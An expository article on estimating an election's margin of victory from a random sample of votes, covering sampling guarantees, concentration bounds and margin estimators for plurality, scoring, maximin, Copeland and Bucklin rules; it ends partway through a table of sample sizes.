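# Estimating an Election's Margin of Victory from a Sample of Votes

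## What the margin of victory is and what estimating it means

The margin of victory of an election is the smallest number of votes that would have to change for the election to have a different winner. It measures how secure the result is. A few misread ballots could have put the wrong person in office if the margin is three votes, but almost no plausible error could have done so if it is 300,000. Anyone who has all the votes can, in principle, compute the margin. Pollsters and election auditors usually cannot read all the votes, or cannot afford to, so researchers have worked out how well one can estimate the margin from a random sample and how many votes the sample must contain.

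### Votes, rules and margins

A vote is what the voter puts on the ballot, which is a single name in most political elections, a ranking of all the candidates in some, and a set of acceptable candidates in others. A voting rule is a function that takes all the votes and returns the winner. Under plurality, the most familiar rule, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate named most often wins. Here n is the number of votes and m is the number of candidates.

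Suppose 1,000 people vote under plurality, 530 for candidate A and 470 for candidate B, so A leads by 60 votes. Changing 30 votes from A to B is enough to produce a tie at 500 each, because each change takes a vote from A and gives one to B, reducing the lead by two. The margin of victory, M, is therefore 30, and the relative margin, γ = M/n, is 30/1,000, or 3 percent.

Definitions differ slightly on whether a tie counts as a different winner. Xia, in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, lets a rule return several winners at once and counts the votes needed to alter that set, so a tie is enough and M is 30. Dey and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, assume a single winner and a fixed way of breaking ties, so M is 30 or 31 depending on whom the tie-break favours. This one-vote difference is negligible when the margin is estimated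 from a sample. Dey and Narahari (2018), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, follow Xia's definition and prove that under plurality 2(M − 1) < lead ≤ 2M, so M is half the lead, rounded up.

Other voting rules may have no such shortcut. Instant-runoff voting (also known as ranked choice voting, or single transferable vote when there is one seat) eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, passes those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one candidate remains. Suppose that of 100 voters, 40 rank A first, 31 rank B first and C second, and 29 rank C first and A second. C drops out, and A beats B by 69 to 31. If two of B's supporters ranked C first instead, B would have 29 first choices to C's 31 and would drop out first. B's ballots would then pass to C, who would beat A by 60 to 40. The margin of victory is therefore at most two votes,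 even though A leads by 38 in the final round.

Another variant counts votes added or removed instead of votes changed. David Cary used this count for instant-runoff elections in 2011. Iceland, Kahng and Saber prove in *Sampling Winners in Ranked Choice Voting* that it is always between M and 2M. In the 530–470 election it equals 60, because B needs 60 more votes to tie.

### The other "margins"

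Writers on audits often use "margin" for the lead. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, give the example of a contest with 10,000 ballots, 4,000 for the reported winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. They take the margin to be 500 votes and divide it by all the ballots to get a "diluted margin" of 5 percent. By the definition above, the margin of victory is 250 votes and the relative margin is 2.5 percent. The full phrase "margin of victory" can also mean the lead. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026), a study of ranked choice elections in New York City and Alaska, calculates it for earlier plurality contests as the difference between the top two candidates. A figure taken from one literature can therefore be off by a factor of two in a formula from the other.

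The reported margin can differ from the true margin because it comes from the published tallies, which may be wrong. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) distinguishes between the diluted margin according to the machine tabulation and the actual diluted margin, which depends only on the physical ballots. If the machines report 530 votes for A and 470 for B, but the paper ballots show 490 for A and 510 for B, then A's reported lead is 60 votes even though B won by 20. An auditor starts out knowing the reported margin but not the true one, which is why an audit is needed.

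A poll's "margin of error" describes the sampling error of a percentage and is unrelated to any of these. For a random poll of 1,000 people and a candidate near 50 percent, it is about 3 percentage points at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Polling more people makes it smaller, whereas the margin of victory is fixed once the votes are in.

### How the sample is drawn

In the standard model, which Dey and Narahari's algorithms use, the sampler draws ℓ votes uniformly at random with replacement, so each of the n votes has a 1/n chance of being picked at every draw. Each draw reveals the entire ballot. If voters rank ten candidates, the sampler sees all ten positions.

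Replacement may seem odd, since no pollster wants to interview the same person twice. Its purpose is to make the draws independent of one another, which is what the standard probability bounds require. When the sample is a small part of the electorate it makes little difference: in 1,000 draws from a million votes, the expected number of pairs of draws that hit the same ballot is about one half. (Iceland and colleagues do without the assumption and sample without replacement.)

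The model assumes nothing about how opinions are distributed. The votes are a fixed list, unknown to the sampler, and the only randomness is in which votes the sampler draws. So a guarantee proved in this model holds for every possible election, whether the voters are evenly split, polarised into blocs or nearly unanimous. By contrast, a theorem of Xia's about the typical size of margins assumes that voters choose their rankings independently from one common distribution. Under that assumption, the margin will very probably grow in proportion to either n or √n for a broad class of rules.

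They do need the draw to be uniform, which is a strong requirement in practice. An official with a complete list of paper ballots can meet it, but an interviewer outside a polling station cannot be sure of meeting it, because some voters hurry past. Dey, Kar and Sanyal (2022), in *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections*, relax the requirement slightly for predicting a plurality winner. They allow samples from an unknown distribution, provided that its distance from uniform is much smaller than the relative margin. Their result does not cover a poll that over-represents one side by more than the gap between the candidates, however many people the poll reaches.

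### Error tolerance and the three guarantees

Only a full count is certain to give the exact margin, so every guarantee for a sample has two parameters. The error tolerance, ε, is how far off the estimate may be. The failure probability, δ, is the chance, over the random draw of votes, that the estimate is off by more than ε. With δ = 0.05, if the sampling were repeated many times on the same election, at least 95 percent of the estimates would be within the tolerance. The sample complexity of a guarantee is the number of votes one must sample to meet it.

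Researchers use three forms of guarantee, which differ in what the error is measured against. Our example is the earlier election scaled up to n = 1,000,000 votes, with M = 30,000 and δ = 0.05 throughout.

An additive guarantee limits the error to a share of all votes, so that the estimate is within εn votes of M with probability at least 1 − δ. If n = 1,000,000, M = 30,000 and ε = 0.01, the allowed error is 10,000 votes, and the estimate must fall between 20,000 and 40,000.

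A multiplicative guarantee bounds the error as a share of the margin M. The estimate lies between (1 − ε)M and (1 + ε)M with probability at least 1 − δ. For M = 30,000 and ε = 0.1, that range is 27,000 to 33,000.

Dey and Narahari introduced a mixed guarantee, written (c, ε, δ), which adds the two kinds of allowance by requiring the estimate to be within cM + εn votes of M with probability at least 1 − δ. With c = 1/3 and ε = 0.01, the allowance is 10,000 + 10,000 votes, so any estimate between 10,000 and 50,000 is acceptable. The guarantee reduces to the additive one when c = 0 and to the multiplicative one, with tolerance c, when ε = 0.

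The choice of guarantee matters most in a close race. With the same million votes but M equal to 300, the additive guarantee accepts anything from 0 to 10,300, so an estimate of a tie and an estimate of ten thousand votes both satisfy it. The mixed guarantee is looser still and accepts estimates up to 10,400. The multiplicative guarantee requires an estimate between 270 and 330, which is far more informative but far harder to achieve. Dey and Narahari chose the mixed form because of this difficulty. They point out that some elections are decided by a single vote, so no sample whose size is independent of n can secure a good multiplicative guarantee for all elections. The mixed form includes the cM term because, under several rules, the quantity that a sample can readily estimate determines the margin only to within a constant factor.

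### Naming the winner, estimating the margin, checking a result

Estimating the margin is easy to confuse with two other tasks that also involve drawing random ballots.

One related problem is naming the winner. Dey and Bhattacharyya require naming the winner with probability at least 1 − δ, given that the margin of victory is at least εn. Here ε sets the minimum margin rather than the allowed error, since a named winner is either right or wrong. Without some such minimum, the task can be hopeless. Iceland and colleagues construct an instant-runoff election with eight ballots and four candidates in which applying the rule to any seven of the ballots gives the wrong winner.

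Estimating the margin doesn't require such a promise, because a guarantee such as the additive one allows imprecise estimates in close elections. But the estimate doesn't always identify the winner. If the relative margin is 0.03 and ε is 0.05, an estimate of zero satisfies the additive guarantee, and nobody could name a winner from it. Conversely, a small sample may leave no real doubt about who won a landslide but not be enough to tell whether the relative margin is 0.2 or 0.3.

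A risk-limiting audit does the remaining task, testing whether a reported winner really won. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that the reported outcome is wrong and reads randomly chosen paper ballots until there is strong evidence against that hypothesis. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the auditor counts every ballot by hand. The risk limit α is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. It does not limit the chance of the opposite mistake, a full hand count of a correct result, which wastes labour but leaves the outcome correct.

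An audit can succeed while revealing very little about the margin. Lindeman and Stark describe a contest in which the reported winner has 60 percent of the valid votes and the risk limit is 10 percent. Under their procedure, the audit stops if the first 14 ballots drawn all show votes for that candidate. Fourteen ballots are far too few to tell whether the winner's true share is 60 percent or 75 percent.

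### Where the problem came from

Research on computing margins grew out of audits. In *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, Rivest, Shen and Xia (2011) proposed judging voting rules partly by how efficiently officials could audit them, which led them to ask how hard the margin is to compute. Xia's 2012 paper answered this for many rules. The computation is trivial for plurality, but for instant-runoff voting it is NP-complete even to decide whether changing one vote could alter the result. A fast general method for that problem would therefore yield fast methods for a huge family of problems widely believed to have none. The practical motive was that voting machines were unreliable. Xia notes that at least thirty American states had reported problems with them by 2007. Officials can check the machines' results against paper records, and they need to check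 fewer records when the margin is larger. All of these computations, however, start from the complete set of votes.

Two papers introduced sampling to this literature in 2015. Dey and Bhattacharyya studied how many sampled votes are enough to identify the winner. They had in mind exit polls and also surveys that no full election will follow, such as one in which residents rank local restaurants. Dey and Narahari, whose paper first appeared at a conference that year, studied how to estimate the margin, for use in both polling and audits. They pointed out that existing practice was circular, because the number of votes a pollster should sample depends on the margin, which the pollster can't find without reading every vote. Dey's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, covered both problems, and Bhattacharyya and Dey published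 a journal article on both in 2021.

These papers treat the electorate as a single pool, but many countries elect winners district by district. Dey, Kar and Sanyal studied that case in 2022, mainly to predict the winner, but they also gave first results on estimating the margin. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (De, Kar and Sanyal, October 2026) sharply reduced the number of votes needed to predict the winner and extended the method from two candidates to any number.

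## Additive error when each voter names one candidate

Under plurality, the margin of victory is half the lead, apart from a rounding of half a vote that hardly matters in a large election. The relative margin can therefore be estimated as half the difference between the highest and second-highest shares of the sampled votes. If 1,000 sampled votes split 540, 410 and 50 among three candidates, the estimate is (0.54 − 0.41)/2 = 0.065, or 65,000 votes in an election with a million votes.

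### Two candidates

With only two candidates, A and B, the task reduces to estimating one proportion. Let p be A's true share of the votes and p̂ A's share of the sample. The relative margin is |p − 1/2|, which is estimated by |p̂ − 1/2|. If p̂ is within ε of p, the estimated margin is within εn votes of the true one.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how often p̂ can be further off than that. It applies to averages of independent quantities that stay within fixed limits. For ℓ sampled votes, each counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, it gives

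Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ℓε²).

To prove the bound, let S be the number of sampled votes for A, so that its expected value is ℓp. For any positive number s, S is at least ℓp + ℓε exactly when exp(s(S − ℓp)) is at least exp(sℓε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by that threshold. Because the draws are independent, the mean of exp(s(S − ℓp)) is a product of ℓ factors, one for each vote, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(ℓs²/8 − sℓε), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2ℓε²). The same argument gives the same bound on the probability that S falls short of ℓp by at least ℓε, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front.

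Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ℓ gives the sample size:

ℓ = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the sample size is 265 votes. For the million-vote election with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it is 18,445 votes. The formula does not depend on the number of votes cast, so the same sample size would also be enough for a hundred million voters. Halving ε quadruples the sample size, while cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases it by only 44 percent.

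Pollsters use smaller samples than Hoeffding's inequality requires. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives 1,067 respondents as enough to estimate a candidate's support to within 3 percentage points at the 95 percent level, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 2,050. The pollsters' figure comes from approximating the distribution of p̂ by a normal curve, which is very accurate at this sample size but not exact. Hoeffding's inequality requires more votes because its bound holds for every p and every ℓ.

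Hoeffding proved that his bound also holds when votes are drawn without replacement, so the sample never needs to be larger than it would be with replacement. In 1974, Robert Serfling tightened the bound by accounting for the fraction of the electorate sampled. His version reduces the sample needed for an election of 1,000 votes from 265 to 210, but the saving is negligible for a large electorate. Bardenet and Maillard improved on Serfling's result in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013), and they mention opinion surveys as one of its uses.

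### More than two candidates

Suppose every candidate's sampled share is within ε of the true share. Then the highest sampled share is within ε of the highest true share, even if different candidates come first in the sample and in the election. The same is true of the second-highest shares. The difference between the top two shares is therefore off by at most 2ε, and half the difference by at most ε. So it is enough for all m sampled shares to be within ε of the true shares at once.

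The obvious method is to apply Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate and add up the failure probabilities. This gives a sample size of ℓ = ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²), which grows only logarithmically with m. Dey and Narahari removed the dependence on m by using the fact that the candidates' votes sum to n.

The proof starts from a Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality that is stronger for rare events. If a candidate's true share is p, the probability that the sampled share is off by more than ε′ is at most 2 exp(−ε′²ℓ/(3p)). Because p is in the denominator, this bound shrinks very fast as p falls. If the sample is large enough that the bound is 0.01 for a candidate with all the votes, it is 0.00005 for a candidate with half of them, and the bounds for two such candidates add up to only 0.0001. Splitting the same votes among more candidates reduces the total further. So however many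 candidates there are, the probability that any share is off by more than ε′ is at most 2 exp(−ε′²ℓ/3), the bound for a single candidate with all the votes.

The proof has a small gap. The Chernoff bound that Dey and Narahari quote covers only deviations up to a candidate's expected count, so it does not apply to candidates whose share is below ε′. A version of the bound for larger deviations closes the gap without changing the sample size.

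For plurality, a different inequality avoids the problem. Suppose the candidates are numbered from 1 to m, and consider the cumulative shares: the fraction of votes for candidate 1, for candidates 1 and 2, and so on. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the chance that at least one cumulative share is off by more than η, in either direction, is at most 2 exp(−2ℓη²), the same as Hoeffding's bound for a single proportion. Each candidate's share is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative shares, so its error is at most 2η. Choosing η = ε/2 gives ℓ = 2 ln(2/δ)/ε², which does not depend on m. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the inequality in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best possible constant in 1990. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) recounts this history and removes a mild restriction on the failure probability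 that Massart had needed.

A third approach needs fewer votes. In *Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm*, Kontorovich and Painsky (2024) take as their baseline the classic result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any share is at most √(1/ℓ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2ℓ)). The first term bounds the average size of the largest error. The second allows for an unlucky sample, whose effect is limited because replacing one sampled vote changes the largest error by at most 1/ℓ.

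The table compares the sample sizes that these arguments give for the additive guarantee.

| Argument | Candidates | Formula for ℓ | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 | ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2 | ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) | 265 | 18,445 |
| Hoeffding for each candidate | 10 | ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) | 381 | 29,958 |
| Baseline bound in Kontorovich and Painsky | any number | (1 + √(ln(1/δ)/2))²/ε² | 634 | 49,457 |
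| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | any number | 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² | 1,060 | 73,778 |
| Dey and Narahari | any number | 12 ln(2/δ)/ε² | 6,358 | 442,666 |

For real ballots, the crude method of treating each candidate separately needs the fewest sampled votes. At δ = 0.01, the baseline bound needs fewer only once there are about 1,600 candidates. Having a bound that doesn't depend on m matters more for surveys with open-ended answers and for theory, where De and colleagues use it to build their algorithm for district elections.

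*Improved Distribution Estimation in $\ell_\infty$* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Livshitz, 2026) proves that, up to a constant factor and for large enough samples, the hardest case for estimating all the candidates' shares at once is a tie between two candidates with half the votes each, so extra candidates can't make the problem much harder.

### Ballots that support k candidates

Dey and Narahari state their result for k-approval, a wider family of rules in which each ballot supports k candidates and the candidate with the most support wins. Plurality is the case k = 1. The margin of victory is still half the lead, rounded up, because changing one ballot can move one unit of support from the winner to the runner-up, and there are always enough ballots that support the winner but not the runner-up. The estimator is therefore still half the difference between the two highest levels of support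 in the sample.

What changes is the total. The candidates' levels of support now sum to k instead of 1, so the chance that any of them is off by more than ε′ is at most 2k exp(−ε′²ℓ/3). With ε′ = ε/2, the additive guarantee holds for

ℓ = (12/ε²) ln(2k/δ).

The sample size again does not depend on the number of candidates, and it grows only logarithmically with k. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, going from k = 1 to k = 3 raises the sample from 6,358 votes to 7,677. Dey and Narahari also prove that, when k is fixed, no sampling method can reduce the sample size by more than a constant factor.

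That constant factor is large, however. For two candidates under plurality, their formula requires exactly 24 times as many votes as Hoeffding's inequality. A factor of six comes from the Chernoff bound, whose exponent is ε′²ℓ/3, while Hoeffding's is 2ε′²ℓ. The remaining factor of four comes from setting ε′ to ε/2. That halving is unnecessary here, since the estimator already halves the difference between the two shares, so each share may be off by the full ε. Neither factor is needed to handle many candidates, because 634 votes are enough for any number of them. Under 3-approval with 20 candidates, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate gives 415 votes, compared with 7,677 from the theorem.

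Dey and Narahari write that 3,600 votes are enough to estimate the relative margin of a plurality election to within 0.1 with probability at least 0.99, but their formula gives 6,358 votes for δ = 0.01. It gives 3,595 for δ = 0.1, so they probably calculated the example for 90 percent confidence and misreported it as 99. The claim is still true, as the smaller figures in the table show. For two candidates, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of a 3,600-vote sample at about 0.027 with 99 percent confidence, well below 0.1.

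### Why close races look less close

The estimator tends to overstate small margins. Suppose A and B are exactly tied and a pollster samples 1,000 votes. The sample has only about a 1 in 40 chance of splitting 500–500. Otherwise, either A or B will be ahead, and the estimated margin will be positive in both cases. The errors cannot cancel, because no estimate can fall below the true value of zero.

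In a tie, A's sampled share minus B's is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√ℓ. Its average absolute value is √(2/(πℓ)). For ℓ = 1,000 sampled votes that is 0.025, an average lead of 2.5 percentage points. The estimated relative margin is half of this, so in an election with a million votes the average estimate would be about 12,600 votes when the true margin is zero.

The bias shrinks quickly as the true lead grows. With 1,000 sampled votes, the sample lead averages 3.0 points when the true lead is 2 points, and 6.1 points when it is 6.

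The additive guarantee already allows for this bias, which in a tie is about a quarter of the tolerance ε if the sampler uses Hoeffding's formula with δ = 0.01. The bias becomes a problem when estimates are combined. Averaging the leads from a hundred such polls of a tied race still gives about 2.5 points, because each reported lead is zero or positive and the errors can't cancel. The remedy is to average A's share minus B's, which is negative when B is ahead, and to take the absolute value only at the end.

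Choosing the leader from the sample can be more misleading when there are many candidates. Kontorovich and Painsky give the example of a survey that asks 100 people for their favourite food when more than 4,000 foods are equally popular. The top food in the sample has at least one vote, so the usual 95 percent interval for its share starts at 0.00025 or higher. Every food's true share is lower than that, so the interval is always wrong. Bounds that hold for all the shares at once avoid this problem because they cover whichever candidate comes first.

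### The pollster's rule for leads

Pollsters have a rule of thumb that the margin of error for a lead is about twice that for one candidate's share. In an example from Pew Research Center, a poll has the Republican at 48 percent and the Democrat at 43 percent, with a margin of error of 3 points for each. The margin of error for the 5-point lead is about 6 points, so the Republican could be between 1 point behind and 11 points ahead. The margin doubles because a sample with too many supporters of one candidate usually has too few of the other.

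This agrees with the sample sizes above. The error in the lead is about twice the error in one candidate's share, but the relative margin is half the lead, so its estimate is about as precise as that of one candidate's share. In Pew Research Center's example, the estimated relative margin is 2.5 percent, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

When other candidates or undecided voters take a sizeable part of the sample, the rule overstates the uncertainty. To see why, score each response +1 if it names the first candidate, −1 if it names the second and 0 otherwise, so that the average score is the lead. If the two candidates' shares are p₁ and p₂, the variance of one score is p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)². Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, uses this to give the margin of error for a lead as

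1.96 √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/ℓ).

Franklin applies the formula to a 2007 poll of 735 Republican primary voters in North Carolina, in which Rudy Giuliani had 31 percent and Newt Gingrich had 25. By the rule of thumb, the margin of error for Giuliani's lead was 7.2 points, so his 6-point lead could have been due to chance. The exact formula gives 5.4 points, which is smaller than the lead. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013) calculate in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls* that the correct margin of error for a lead is usually between one and two times the reported margin of error, depending on the top two candidates' combined share of the vote. An additive guarantee that holds for every election has to allow for the worst case, in which those two candidates receive all the votes.

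Everything above concerns only sampling error. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23 percent missed the lead by more than the theoretical margin of error, whereas sampling error alone should cause about 5 percent to miss by that much. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, argue that pollsters should report a wider margin that also covers problems such as people declining to answer. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes uniform draws, so it doesn't account for these problems either.

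### When the margin is smaller than the tolerance

If every sampled share is within ε of the truth, the leader in the sample is certain to be the real winner only when the relative margin γ is greater than ε. The sampler does not know γ but can check whether the estimated margin is greater than ε. If it is, the sampled lead exceeds 2ε, which is more than errors of ε in both shares could produce, so the leader in the sample is the real winner. This conclusion can be wrong only if some share is off by more than ε, which happens with probability at most δ.

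When γ is below ε, the sample may well put the wrong candidate first. Suppose A beats B by 510,000 votes to 490,000, so that γ = 0.01, and the sampler draws 265 votes to satisfy ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. B will lead in about 37 percent of such samples. If B leads by 6 points, the estimated relative margin is 0.03. This is within 0.1 of the true value, 0.01, so the estimate meets the guarantee even though the sample has the wrong candidate in front.

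## Mixed error guarantees for other voting rules

Under plurality, half the winner's lead gives the margin exactly. Most rules for ranked ballots have no count that does this, but several have one that stays within a fixed factor of the margin. Dey and Narahari based their estimators for these rules on such counts.

### Bracketing the margin

Suppose that a quantity D, computed from the votes, always lies between aM and bM for two known constants a and b. Dividing D by (a + b)/2 gives a figure that differs from M by at most cM, where

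c = (b − a)/(b + a).

For example, if D lies between M and 2M, dividing D by 1.5 gives a value between 2M/3 and 4M/3, so c = 1/3. This divisor minimizes the worst-case error, because a larger one would lower the bottom of that range and a smaller one would raise the top.

Sampling adds another error. If the estimate of D is off by ηn votes, the estimate of M changes by 2ηn/(a + b). This error shrinks as the sample grows, but the error cM comes from the gap between D and M and would remain even after a full count, so the guarantee has to be mixed, with one term for each error.

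The bracket also gives a range for the true margin from an estimate. When a = 1 and b = 2, an estimate of 30,000 votes implies a margin between 22,500 and 45,000, apart from sampling error.

### Scoring rules and approval voting

A positional scoring rule gives each candidate points according to their position on each ballot, and the candidate with the most points wins. The best-known example for ranked ballots is the Borda count, which gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to zero for last. Dey and Bhattacharyya mention its use in Icelandic parliamentary elections.

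Let α₁ be the number of points for first place, with last place worth zero, and let the gap be the winner's total minus the runner-up's. Dey and Narahari prove that

α₁(M − 1) < gap ≤ 2α₁M.

The upper limit holds because changing one ballot can take at most α₁ points from the winner and give at most α₁ to a rival. For the lower limit, suppose a ballot ranks the winner above the runner-up. Rewriting it with the runner-up first and the winner last reduces the gap by at least α₁. There are at least M such ballots, since rewriting all of them would put the runner-up ahead on every ballot. If the gap were α₁(M − 1) or less, rewriting M − 1 of them would close it, which contradicts the definition of M.

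So gap/α₁ lies between M and 2M, up to an error of one vote. The estimator is the sampled gap, scaled up to n votes and divided by 1.5α₁. It satisfies the mixed guarantee with c = 1/3.

Two Borda elections, each with 1,000 voters and five candidates, show how much information the gap can leave out. Each voter gives the candidates 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from most to least preferred.

| | Ballots | A's points | B's points | Fall in the gap per changed ballot | M |
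|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election 1 | 600 rank A, B, C, D, E; 400 rank B, A, C, D, E | 3,600 | 3,400 | 5 | 40 |
| Election 2 | 240 rank A, C, D, E, B; 760 rank B, A, C, D, E | 3,240 | 3,040 | 8 | 25 |

A wins both elections by 200 points. In Election 1, A's supporters rank B second, so when one of them moves B to first place and A to last, B gains only one point and A loses four. In Election 2, A's supporters rank B last, so the same change gains B four points and A still loses four. Because the gap is 200 points in both elections, the estimator returns 200/(1.5 × 4), or about 33 votes, for each. This is a sixth too low for Election 1 and a third too high for Election 2, and the latter is the largest error that c = 1/3 allows.

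The same error appears even with two candidates. In the 530–470 election, the Borda gap is 60 points and α₁ = 1, so the estimate approaches 40 votes as the sample grows, although M is 30.

The sampled ballots contain enough information to do better. Xia gives a fast exact method for scoring rules. For each rival, it sorts the ballots by how many more points they give the winner than the rival, then rewrites them from the top of the list until the rival catches up. Running this method on the sampled ballots and scaling up the answer would give about 4 percent in Election 1 and about 2.5 percent in Election 2.

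Approval voting, which the Mathematical Association of America has used, avoids the problem. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. As under k-approval, M is half the gap, rounded up, so c = 0. The sample size depends on m instead of k because a voter may approve all m candidates.

### Maximin

The maximin rule compares candidates head to head. Candidate x's pairwise lead over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x, so it is negative if more voters prefer y. A candidate's maximin score is their smallest pairwise lead over any opponent, and the candidate with the highest score wins.

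Changing one ballot moves any pairwise lead by at most two. The winner's score can therefore fall by two and a rival's rise by two, so the gap between the top two scores is at most 4M. For the lower bound, let x be the opponent against whom the winner does worst. If a ballot ranks the winner above x, rewriting it with the runner-up first and the winner last lowers the winner's score by two and does not lower the runner-up's. Rewriting half as many ballots as the gap therefore closes it, so the gap is at least 2M, apart from rounding. The estimator divides the gap by 3, which again gives c = 1/3.

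### Copeland

Under the Copeland rule, a candidate scores one point for each opponent they beat head to head and α points for each tie, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The candidate with the highest score wins.

The gap between Copeland scores is a poor guide to the margin because the scores ignore how many votes each pairwise win is by. Xia devised a better quantity, Γ, which is the smallest relative margin between the winner w and any rival x. The relative margin between w and x is the smallest whole number t for which x's Copeland score would be at least equal to w's if all of w's pairwise leads fell by 2t votes and all of x's rose by 2t. This is different from M/n, which is called the relative margin elsewhere.

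Γ cannot exceed M, because changing M ballots moves no pairwise lead by more than 2M. Xia also proves that

M ≤ 2(⌈log m⌉ + 1)Γ,

where the logarithm is to base 2. The proof builds up the changes in Γ rounds, each of which must lower w's lead over every opponent whom w still beats. More than half of the voters rank w above any one of these opponents, so some ballot must rank w above at least half of them. Rewriting that ballot with x first and w last deals with those opponents, and the next ballot deals with at least half of the rest. After ⌈log m⌉ + 1 ballots none remain. The same number of ballots raises x's standing against every opponent who beats x, which accounts for the factor of 2.

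When m is a power of two, Γ therefore lies between M/(2(log m + 1)) and M, and the bracketing formula gives

c = (2 log m + 1)/(2 log m + 3).

For eight candidates, log m = 3, Γ lies between M/8 and M, and c = 7/9. The estimator multiplies Γ by 16/9. Dey's thesis prints a natural logarithm in this formula, which would make c about 0.72 instead of 0.78, but the halving argument requires base 2.

In an example with a million voters and eight candidates, A beats each of the others by 20,000 votes and B beats everyone except A. If t is below 10,000, A still beats all seven opponents and no rival can beat more than six. At t = 10,000, A only ties with each opponent and B catches up, so Γ = 10,000. M is also 10,000, because rewriting that many ballots with B first and A last makes B tie A head to head. However, the estimator returns about 17,800 even when given the exact pairwise leads.

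A guarantee with c = 7/9 is very loose. If M is 45,000 and ε = 0.01, it allows any estimate from 0 to 90,000. Dey and Narahari acknowledge that their result is weak when there are many candidates, and they suggest using it for polls and audits, which often have few. But c is 3/5 even for two candidates, when Copeland is the same as majority rule and half the lead gives M directly. Dey and Narahari add that an easily computed quantity closer to M than Γ would improve both the sampling method and the best known algorithm for approximating M from all the votes.

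### A flaw in the Bucklin result

Under the Bucklin rule, a candidate's score is the smallest j such that more than half of the voters rank that candidate in their top j places, and the candidate with the lowest score wins. Let nⱼ(x) be the number of voters who rank candidate x in their top j places.

For a winner w, Dey and Narahari define Δ as the smallest value of nⱼ(w) − nⱼ(x) + 1 over all rivals x and depths j at which w has a majority and x does not. In a lemma, they state that Δ/2 ≤ M ≤ Δ, which would give c = 1/3. The upper bound is correct, but the following 100 votes are a counterexample to the lower bound.

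| Voters | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | x |
| 24 | w | y |
| 24 | w | z |
| 48 | x | w |
| 2 | y | w |
| 1 | z | w |

No candidate has a majority of first choices. All 100 voters rank w in their top two, while only 49 rank x there, 26 rank y and 25 rank z, so w wins at depth 2. The smallest value of the expression at depth 2 is 100 − 49 + 1 = 52. At depth 3 it is at least 51, because w still has all 100 voters and an eligible rival has at most 50. By the lemma, M would have to be at least 26. But if three voters move x to first place, x wins with 51 first choices, so M is at most 3.

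The proof is right that at some depth j, the changes must leave x with a majority and w without one. It then assumes that Δ covers this depth, but Δ covers only depths at which w had a majority before the changes. In the example, this excludes depth 1, where w had 49 votes and x wins after the changes. Dey's 2016 thesis repeats the lemma and its proof. The result is best checked against the later journal article, Bhattacharyya and Dey (2021), *Predicting winner and estimating margin of victory in elections using sampling*, before anyone relies on it.

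The lemma is easy to repair. Write [u]⁺ for u if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and take n to be even. Replace Δ with the minimum, over every rival x and every depth j from 1 to m − 1, of

[nⱼ(w) − n/2]⁺ + [n/2 + 1 − nⱼ(x)]⁺.

The first term is the number of ballots on which w must drop out of the top j, and the second is the number on which x must enter it. Changing a number of ballots equal to their sum is always enough for x to beat w. Since one changed ballot can both remove w and add x, the number needed may be as small as the larger term, which is at least half the sum. The minimum therefore lies between M and 2M, and c = 1/3 again. In the example, the minimum is 0 + 3 = 3, at depth 1.

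This version measures how many ballots must change to defeat w outright. Dey and Narahari also count a tie as a change of outcome, which can make the margin much smaller under Bucklin. Suppose 50 voters rank w first and x second, 25 rank y first and w second, and 25 rank z first and w second. Moving x into second place on one more ballot gives x a majority at depth 2 and a tie with w, but beating w outright takes 26 changed ballots. If ties count, the first term should use nⱼ₋₁(w), the number of voters who rank w in their top j − 1, because x only has to reach a majority no later than w does. Xia's exact algorithm for Bucklin uses the same comparison. With this change, Dey and Narahari's estimator works at the sample size they state.

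### Sample sizes

The table gives Dey and Narahari's sample sizes, with the corrected quantity for Bucklin. The last column is for eight candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| Rule | Quantity estimated | Range | c | Formula for ℓ | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | gap in approvals | 2M | 0 | (12/ε²) ln(2m/δ) | 8,854 |
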